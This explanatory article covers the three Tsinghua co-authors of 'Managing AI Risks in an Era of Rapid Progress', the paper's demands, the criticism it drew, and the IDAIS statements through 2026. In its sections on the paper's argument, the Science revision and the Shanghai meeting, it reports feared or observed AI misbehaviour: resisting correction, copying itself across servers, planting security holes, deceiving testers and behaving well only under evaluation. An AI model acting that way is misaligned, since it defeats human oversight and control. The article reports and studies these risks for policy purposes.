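# Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin as co-authors of "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress"

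## The three Tsinghua professors and how they came to sign

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin are professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All three co-authored "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a short paper on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, with some of the best-known AI researchers in the West. The paper had 24 authors and came out on 24 October 2023, eight days before the British government opened an international summit on the same dangers at Bletchley Park.

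The first two names on *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The paper argued that companies were racing to build systems that pursue goals by themselves, and that nobody yet knew how to make such systems safe. It called for far more safety research and for rules on the most capable systems. A revised version appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a co-author, told TIME that governments had accepted the risks were real and were asking AI researchers what to do, and that the paper was an answer.

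### The summit and Beijing's own proposal

The Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023 dealt with frontier AI, meaning the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes Britain's invitation to China as a strategic calculation made despite significant controversy. Beijing accepted and sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Wu offered more Chinese collaboration on an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). China then joined the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "serious, even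 catastrophic, harm" from frontier models.

China's foreign ministry had also published its own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 20 October 2023, four days before the paper. The ministry backed discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI and called for technology to prevent AI risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, includes the relevant passages in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of Chinese statements.

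A Chinese professor who called for international rules on AI that week was asking, in broad terms, for what his own government had just asked for, so the political risk of signing was probably smaller than it looked from abroad. The published paper could not have prompted the Initiative, which came first.

### Who the three are

Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, which he received in 2000 for work on the theory of computation. Jin (2025) reports in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Yao, a native of Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967, worked at several American universities and returned in 2004 to join Tsinghua. His institute there houses the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and laboratories. He also heads Tsinghua's new College of AI,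 and Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise, as Singer and colleagues note. Fortune (2024), covering a later appeal that Yao had joined, described him as the mentor of some of China's most successful technology entrepreneurs. Few people could lend such a paper more scientific authority in China, and the organisers made use of it. The University of Oxford (2024) named four co-authors when it announced the *Science* version, and Yao was the second.

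Xue is a scholar of public policy who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired an advisory body of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. He is also dean of the Schwarzman Scholars programme, a master's degree at Tsinghua that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. He is the one of the three whose ordinary work is writing rules, and he had been doing it for the Chinese government well before Bengio and Hinton began campaigning publicly about AI.

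Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. After the Bletchley summit, he served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which the British government set up to review the evidence on AI risks and which Bengio led.

Zhang, a former president of Baidu, was one of several co-authors with business ties. The disclosures to the *Science* version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), list among others a chief technology officer (Shai Shalev-Shwartz, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye) and several founders of start-ups. A co-author, apparently Jan Brauner of Oxford, wrote in an online discussion that the attraction of the project was its authorship by top academics from both the West and China, "with no participation from industry".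 That is right in the sense that no AI company took part.

### Who had signed before

Five months earlier, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers signed it, including Zhang. TechNode (2023), a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted him among three Chinese experts in the first 370 or so signatories, along with his Tsinghua colleague Xianyuan Zhan and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

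Yao and Xue were not among them, and there is no sign that they joined later. A 2024 copy of the list has nearly 200 names, including people at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance, but neither professor. The copy breaks off before the end of the list, so either may have signed late. The copy shows that at least 14 of the 24 people who wrote the October 2023 paper had signed the extinction sentence by then. Zhang was one of them, but on this evidence Yao and Xue were newcomers.

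Nobody has publicly explained why they joined in October and not in May. Yao and Zhang probably joined through a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists that they convened earlier in October with Russell and Bengio, the paper's lead author. The meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford, was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Six people who signed its statement also co-wrote the October 2023 paper: the four conveners, plus Dawn Song of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto. Xue did not sign the Ditchley statement, and how he came to join the paper is unknown.

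The tone may also have helped. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who had not signed the earlier open letters, told TIME that he signed this one because its cautious optimism was closer to his own view. Before it discusses extinction, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" includes one sentence saying that well-managed AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards. The May statement was too short to include even that. We can only guess whether the tone mattered to Yao or Xue as it did to Abbeel.

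### What authorship shows

The October 2023 paper lists 24 authors, who by academic convention answer for its content. An open letter has a few drafters, and then hundreds or thousands of people add their names to the finished text. TIME first described the paper as an open letter and corrected itself on the day of publication.

Still, authorship here is weaker evidence than it would be for a laboratory study with four authors. The authors called the text a "short consensus paper". TIME's reporter judged that the recommendations were not new, and that the co-authors were endorsing what AI policy researchers worried about extreme risks already believed. The recommendations closely matched the most popular ones in a survey of experts from that May. On that reading, Yao, Xue and Zhang mostly contributed their agreement.

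The order of names fits this. Yao is third, Zhang seventh and Xue eighth in a list that begins with its most famous members. Brauner and Sören Mindermann, two younger researchers then at Oxford, come last, with asterisks marking them as equal contributors and corresponding authors. This suggests that they organised the project and did most of the drafting while the senior authors commented, but no public account found so far sets out who wrote which part.

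One small possible sign of Xue's involvement is a pair of citations in the *Science* version. Bengio and colleagues argue there that regulators need expertise and the power to act quickly, so that laws do not go out of date, and they cite two of Xue's articles on "agile governance" from the journal *Chinese Public Administration*. The October 2023 paper makes the same argument without the citations. Xue may have supplied them during the revision, but another author may equally have added them to give the reference list some Chinese scholarship.

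However, in an online discussion, apparently about keeping the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the author list after his death, someone involved in the paper wrote that the other authors had not gone through a further round of approval for the final edits either. The writer added "if I remember right". If this is accurate, Yao, Xue and Zhang approved a late draft of the *Science* version but not its final wording. That is common in papers with many authors, and it gives no reason to think that any of them disagreed with the result. But it is a reason not to read much into a single phrase in the *Science* version as if each of them had chosen it.

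Four of the paper's 24 authors had posts in China, though most accounts mention only three. The fourth, Gao Qiqi, worked at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Most accounts presumably omit Gao because the name is sixteenth on the list and far less known abroad than those of the Tsinghua professors. The *Science* version has 25 authors, since Trevor Darrell of Berkeley joined for the revision.

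### What they say in China

A Chinese professor risks little by signing an English-language paper if he never repeats its message at home. What each man has said in China therefore matters too, though it needs careful reading. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay about three other scientists, argues that prominent Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. It adds that they have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled its own view, so what they choose to talk about is some indication of what they think. The essay also argues that the more recent and less substantive an expert's engagement is, the more likely it is that he mainly wants to look farsighted.

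Xue does well by that test. The 2021 ethical norms, which demanded human control, were a Chinese document for Chinese developers and came out more than a year before ChatGPT. A committee wrote them, so they are better evidence of what Xue was willing to put forward than of what he privately feared. In 2024 he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good, much like disease control, where one country's effort protects all the others and each is tempted to leave the spending to someone else. The idea had already appeared in the Ditchley statement of October 2023, which he had not signed.

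Xue's more recent remarks are about institutions. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said of the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI that "these efforts are fragmented and not as effective as they should be". MIRI quotes this and counts Xue among Chinese scientists who have voiced concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the quotation does not support that. It was Zeng Yi, on the same panel, who said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence from causing catastrophe. The main evidence of Xue's views on extinction is the text he co-authored with Bengio and Hinton, while his own remarks express worry about weak coordination.

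Yao is much blunter. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he told the audience that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, in the speech that Singer and colleagues quote. Nothing in the October 2023 paper is as stark. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" warns that unchecked AI "could" end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, whereas Yao said that people would be eliminated if they did nothing. The conference draws many foreign guests, so he was not speaking only to a home audience. But it is also a showcase for the Chinese AI industry, which makes it an odd place to win Western favour at the hosts' expense.

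He has kept to the theme since. In June 2025, in a remark that MIRI quotes, he warned that large models will start deceiving people when they are clever enough, and he asked for existential risks to be taken seriously. A month later, back at the Shanghai conference, he told the Chinese business news service Yicai that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across most kinds of intellectual work, was arriving faster than expected. Jin reports that he was worried because the new systems come with no theoretical guarantees, whereas the designer of a traditional algorithm can prove what it will do. He also said that people everywhere could live better if safety governance works.

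Yao and Zhang are also on the eleven-member senior advisory panel of *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a long survey led from Peking University. *AI Deception* defines a system as deceptive, whatever its intentions, when its output gives someone a false belief and the person then acts on that belief in a way that benefits the system. It concludes that current training and testing methods struggle to detect or remove such behaviour, because a model may learn to appear well-behaved without being so. Yao said something similar in June, though as advisers he and Zhang do not necessarily agree with everything in the survey.

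Of the three, Zhang has said the least about AI risk in his own name, and his public record on it consists mainly of things he signed or advised. His clearest statement comes from the Ditchley meeting, where he called it "crucial" that governments and AI companies put large sums into research and engineering to make frontier systems safe. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints this next to stricter demands from Bengio and Russell. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they train or deploy a system, and Russell added that those who cannot do so must not build it, "Full stop." Zhang asked for money and engineering, the half of the October 2023 paper that an AI company would find easier to accept. But he signed the other half too, and he had already signed the extinction sentence, which made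 him the first of the three to join an international warning about AI.

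## What the paper asked governments and companies to do

About half of the October 2023 paper explains why advanced AI could be dangerous, and its demands on governments and companies depend on that explanation.

### The argument

Bengio and colleagues begin by saying that companies are racing to create generalist AI, which would match or exceed people at most mental work, and they cite the websites of OpenAI and DeepMind. The companies could afford to try. Alphabet, Google's parent, held about $114 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive had put the cost of creating its GPT-4 model at more than $100 million. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know when generalist AI will arrive, but they ask readers to take seriously the possibility that it will outperform people in many critical fields "within this decade or the next".

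Such systems are more dangerous when they act by themselves. AI had little autonomy in 2023, but developers had already adapted GPT-4 to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments. Nobody knew how to reliably give an autonomous system the right goals. The *Science* version explains why in more detail. Developers train a system by rewarding a measurable result that never quite matches what they want, so the system may learn to pursue that result instead. It may also pursue unintended goals when it meets situations that its training data left out. A malicious user could also give it a harmful goal.

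A system with the wrong goal might resist correction, because being corrected would keep it from reaching that goal. It could copy itself across servers as computer worms do, win people's trust, acquire money, or plant security holes in the code it writes. But people could lose control even if no system resisted correction. A company whose rivals let AI make decisions unchecked may have to drop human checks, which are slow and expensive. Governments and armies face the same pressure. After enough of these choices, AI would be running critical parts of society, and people might be unable to regain control.

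Yao, Xue, Zhang and their co-authors conclude that research and government oversight must change before such systems exist. In the *Science* version they add that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh" those of preparing too early. This step is the easiest to dispute, because someone who accepts their claims about goals and control may still see no urgency if they think dangerous autonomy is fifty years away. The paper gives no probability for a catastrophe and no estimate of what early action would cost, so the comparison is a judgment. Its main support is the example of climate change, which took decades to acknowledge and confront.

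### The demands

The October 2023 paper makes these demands:

| Addressed to | Demand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Major tech companies and public funders | Spend at least a third of the AI research and development (R&D) budget on safety and ethical use | Voluntary |
| Regulators | Require registration of models, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use | Binding |
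| Regulators | Obtain access to advanced systems before deployment, to test them for dangerous capabilities | Binding |
| Regulators | Set national and international safety standards that depend on a model's capabilities | Binding |
| Regulators | Hold frontier developers and owners liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented | Binding |
| Governments | Be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to require access controls and security against state-level hackers | Binding, once governments use the powers |
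| Major AI companies | Publish detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny | Voluntary, until regulation is in place |

On launch day, Insurance Journal (2023) noted that no broad AI safety rules existed yet, so nearly everything in the "binding" rows needed new laws. On licensing, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" asks governments only to have powers ready for future systems, such as ones that could escape human control, and does not ask them to use those powers at once.

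If-then commitments are a stopgap. In such a commitment, a company might promise to hold back a model if tests show it can help make a biological weapon. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, the authors said such company policies cannot replace proper government regulation. The spending demand is also voluntary, but it has no end date, and the authors do not propose to write it into law.

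The most specific objection, made publicly by some developers and commentators, was that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford to get a licence. Bengio told TIME this was "completely false" because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need one. Russell said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants still open every year.

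Bengio's reply holds only while dangerous models remain expensive to train. He and his colleagues report that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these gains make a given training run about 3.5 times cheaper every year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23 million in three years. By then, a licence requirement set at a fixed level of capability would reach much smaller firms. Limiting the requirement to the few most capable systems would spare those firms, but models as dangerous as those licensed today would no longer need a licence. Bengio and his colleagues leave open which approach they want.

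### A third of the budget

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* asks companies to spend a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. This is its only numerical demand. The scientists who met at Ditchley had asked for a similar share earlier that month. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* version, co-author Hadfield said that a third "should be the minimum".

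"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" describes a third of the budget as "comparable" to what companies spend on capabilities, meaning on making systems more powerful. That description is generous, because if a company spends $3 billion of a $9 billion budget on safety and the other $6 billion on capabilities, it spends twice as much on capabilities as on safety.

The company could comply in more than one way. Suppose it now spends $300 million on safety and $8.7 billion on capabilities. It could move $2.7 billion from capabilities to safety, which would slow its capability work. Or it could leave the capability budget alone and raise safety spending to $4.35 billion, for a total of about $13 billion, which would satisfy the demand without slowing its capability work.

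Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats a version of this choice as an economics problem, asking whether extra computing power for safety should come from capability research or from serving customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's model, capability research is the better source once it takes more than about 64 percent of computing power. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The model rests on assumed risks, so its result is an argument about where to find the computing power, not a measurement.

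It is hard to say how far companies were from spending a third on safety in 2023. The *Science* version estimates that 1–3 percent of AI publications concern safety. If budgets were split the same way, the company with $9 billion would be spending $90 million to $270 million on safety, and would have to multiply that by 11 to 33 to reach a third.

But spending isn't proportional to the number of papers published. The estimate covers AI research in general, including work at universities that have no frontier models. It also counts every paper equally, whether the work needed a laptop or a data center. Epoch AI, a research group that breaks down AI companies' spending, lists computing power for R&D as a separate category, and a count of papers leaves that cost out.

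Companies also choose what to publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The safety share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but Finke doubted that the count reflected companies' real priorities. Readers soon pointed out that it had missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its safety work, which made Anthropic look worse than it is. They added that the leading companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, which makes every company look better.

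### Could anyone audit it?

Neither version of the paper defines "safety and ethical use" precisely enough for an accountant to apply. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and easier to sell.

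*Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore count ordinary product improvement as safety work and reach the one-third spending target without changing much.

The authors do not seem to have answered this objection in public, but the *Science* version partly resolves it. They now direct the money to a list of research problems, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, and an auditor could check spending against that list. But the same sentence also includes "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", which could cover almost anything.

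*Safetywashing* proposes a stricter rule, under which only research goals that can be separated from general gains in capability count as safety. This rule would be easier to audit, but it would exclude part of the list in "Managing AI Risks", whose authors acknowledge that some aspects of robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in new situations, improve as models grow. The objection to the wording is right, because nobody could enforce the one-third figure as written, but the figure still roughly indicates how far the authors wanted priorities to move.

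### What the *Science* version added

In October 2023, Yao, Xue, Zhang and their co-authors wanted regulators to test advanced systems before deployment. By May 2024 they were stressing the limits of such tests. A test may reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the capability may appear only in a slightly different setting or after a later upgrade. An advanced model might also behave well only during testing. A regulator who approves every model that passes in effect treats AI as "safe unless proven unsafe".

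Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a safety case, as companies already do in aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The developer would identify the hazards, describe the safeguards and show that the system will not cross certain red lines, things that AI must never do or be able to do. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, have its own experts and outside auditors check the argument, and hold the developer liable if the claims prove false.

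Yao, Xue, Zhang and their co-authors think that people who disagree about the future of AI could still agree on this rule, because a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe. The rule is much harsher for a very strong system. The October 2023 paper says that nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous AI safe or test its safety properly. If that is true, no developer could write an honest safety case for such a system, and the rule would amount to a ban until the science improved. The co-authors seem to accept something like this, since they write that if safety remains too difficult, "extreme governance measures" will be necessary to stop companies from cutting corners.

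Another addition is rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches stated capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators could then act without first agreeing on a forecast. But someone has to notice that a system has reached a milestone, and the authors explain that tests can miss dangerous capabilities. They therefore recommend large safety margins, which in practice means setting the trigger well below the dangerous level.

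The *Science* version also calls for auditors to have on-site access from the start of development. They would be able to inspect the model's inner workings and fine-tune it (train it further). Early access matters because a model that can break into computer systems may do damage inside the company before anyone decides to release it.

The powers that governments should have ready now also included restricting the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in key social roles, and halting their deployment as well as their development. These measures would need funding, and the Oxford press release compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. In the same release, Russell said the authors were calling for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct".

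### Criticism of the focus on extreme risk

Critics mostly objected to the wider campaign about extreme risk, not to this paper in particular. VentureBeat's coverage of the launch mentioned that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had resisted similar calls because he thought current risks did not justify such urgent measures. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that a week later LeCun complained that hypothetical dangers were drawing attention away from real ones such as the exploitation of workers. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of stoking fear to get regulation that suited them. That accusation does not apply well to the October 2023 paper, since no AI company took part in it.

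An essay from the same month on Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier, linked the "doomsaying" to a wealthy technology elite and to philosophies that dwell on the far future. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) grants that extreme risks are possible but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that talk of extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and may turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general.

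"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" anticipated the objection that attention to future harms distracts from present ones. It acknowledged that harms such as algorithmic discrimination were already evident, and argued that dealing with both present and future harms "is not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Incident reporting is a good example, since a regulator could use the same system to learn of a biased hiring tool and of a model that evaded its operators. Brauner had made a similar case with Alan Chan in TIME that August, comparing AI to climate change, where governments have to deal with today's air pollution and also prevent worse weather later.

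The spending demand supports them. It covers ethical use, so a company could spend its whole third on bias and privacy and still comply. The *Science* version added the word "extreme" to the title, but also added the reduction of bias to the list of research problems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the worry about one concern crowding out the other may be overstated. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on present harms while criticising one that focused on the largest models. So politicians can attend to both, though this does not show whether they would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The point about researchers is harder to answer, because a researcher who spends a year on one problem does not spend it on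 another.

### Where the demands stand in late 2026

No leading Western company is known to spend a third of its AI R&D budget on safety. OpenAI had pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to the control of superintelligent AI, over four years, but it did so before the paper appeared, and the pledge was not a share of its whole budget. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, an opinion column based on rough staffing estimates, Olson (2026) likened investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside spending on capabilities. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, a third of which would be about $3.25 billion.

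Companies have made more progress on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found these commitments often vague and explicitly preliminary. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still judged the frameworks to have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

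The institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so voluntary commitments are becoming legal duties. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission of them, assess their risks and report serious incidents. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These laws cover much of what the authors wanted regulators to require, but neither makes companies obtain a licence before training a model.

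Early access for auditors and pauses in development still depend largely on the companies. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the company would host outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

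## The five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2026

When the October 2023 paper came out, Yao and Zhang had just founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Bengio and Russell. At each meeting, Chinese and Western scientists draft and sign a joint statement. Diplomats call such talks Track II because the participants are experts who do not represent their governments. The scientists met five times between October 2023 and April 2026, and their demands changed as AI improved.

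FAR.AI, a non-profit working to make AI systems trustworthy, organised the first meeting, as its staff describe in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the event, then co-founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a project under FAR.AI's sponsorship and became independent in the second half of 2024.

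The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. But people from AI companies have signed the statements. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice.

| Meeting | Main danger | Main demands | Who signed, of the three |
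|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 18–20 October 2023 | Misuse soon, loss of control later | Registration, audits, shutdown procedures, a third of AI R&D for safety | Yao, Zhang |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI | Red lines on self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, deception, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Yao, Xue, Zhang |
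| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurance frameworks, independent research on safety and verification | Yao, Xue, probably Zhang |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Systems that deceive people and escape control | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, research on safe design | Yao, Xue, probably Zhang |
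| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Testing and delayed release under a legal compact, access controls, stronger defences | Yao, Zhang; Xue unconfirmed |

Yao is the only one of the three who certainly signed all five. Lists of the Venice signatories differ on whether they include Zhang. The series' page lists him as a signatory, as Futurism did at the time, and *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), an account of the meeting by his institute, Tsinghua AIR, places him among the scientists who met there. An error in one list is more likely than a refusal to sign a statement from a series he helped to found.

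Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, names Yao and Xue among the signatories of the Shanghai statement. It names only some signatories, so Zhang's absence is weak evidence that he did not sign. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang signed the London statement and does not mention Xue.

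### Ditchley Park, October 2023

According to Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, the meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023, a few days before the paper appeared. The organisers released the statement about a week after the paper, on the eve of the Bletchley summit. Both texts call for a third of AI R&D spending, but because the two groups overlapped, the dates don't show which group thought of the figure first.

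Nineteen people signed the statement at Ditchley. They saw misuse as the more immediate danger, because users could easily bypass developers' safety filters and frontier systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. The statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in English and Chinese, concludes that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version has "will" instead of "may".

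The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine frontier developers. Developers would also have to predict for the authorities how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. A regulator could then compare the predictions with the results, and repeated failures would show that a developer does not understand its own system.

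If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. The signatories asked governments to cooperate on building the capacity to do this but did not explain how it would work. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no government can find and delete every copy.

The Ditchley demand on spending is stricter than the October 2023 paper's because it reserves a third of spending for AI safety alone, without counting ethical use. Government agencies would have to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

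Just before the Bletchley summit, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese academics attending it had signed the statement. It described the proposals as more focused on existential risk than President Biden's new executive order or the EU's draft AI Act. It gave the spending demand as 30 percent, but the figure is "one third" in both the English and Chinese versions of the statement. The newspaper also reported a call for an international regulatory body, whereas the signatories had asked only for an "international coordination process" and a global network of research and governance institutions. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* later mistakenly placed the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where the summit was held.

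### Beijing and Venice, 2024

In March 2024 the scientists turned the idea of red lines into a list. They wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Xue and Hinton signed for the first time, joining Yao and Zhang. In the statement, quoted from the Financial Times in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, the scientists compared the task to the Cold War cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

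Six months later, in Venice, the scientists took up the problem of how to tell when a system is close to having a forbidden capability, since a list of such capabilities is of little use otherwise. Xue and Fu Ying, who heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, took part remotely. The Venice statement contains the most detailed plan of the five for governing AI. It appears in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

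Under the Venice plan, a developer regularly tests its models for dangerous capabilities. A model that stays below an "early-warning threshold" needs little further checking. A model above the threshold may be close to a red line, so the developer must submit a safety case. The signatories wanted the safety case to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Governments could require independent experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it under conditions the safety case did not cover.

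Under the plan, each country would also set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and a new international body would bring these authorities together. The body would make sure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, such as registering models and agreeing on warning signs that trigger action. States could enforce the rules on each other by opening their markets only to companies that met global standards.

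No government would accept such an arrangement if it could not tell whether its rivals were cheating. The signatories therefore asked for research on ways to verify claims about AI systems without exposing secrets. An auditor might inspect a developer's records, software might keep a log that nobody can alter, or a mechanism on AI chips might reveal a large undeclared training run. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had made international agreements possible during earlier tensions. But many of these methods had yet to be invented, so the plan depended on the research they wanted funded.

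### Shanghai, July 2025

The earlier statements had mostly described loss of control as a future danger. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control, and they supported this with examples and case studies. Concordia AI, whose chief executive was one of the signatories, considers this shift from future to present danger the main difference from earlier statements. The claim concerns only some systems, and a system that deceives its testers in an experiment may seldom deceive people in ordinary use.

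Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which ran this meeting with the Safe AI Forum and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. He and the other signatories asked for rigorous safety evaluations of advanced models, including red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also wanted monitoring before and after release, and research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safety later.

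The scientists' demand for red lines also changed, from a ban on systems with certain capabilities in Beijing to a global ban on certain actions by AI in Shanghai. In Shanghai they wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification. A forbidden action is easier to check in one respect, because it may leave a trace in a system's logs. However, the scientists' main worry in Shanghai was that systems deceive the people checking them, and a deceptive system could appear to respect every red line.

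### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The statement, in both languages, is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This time the scientists concentrated on how people might misuse AI. They argued that AI was making it easier for malicious groups and individuals to cause harm, and increasing the harm they could cause.

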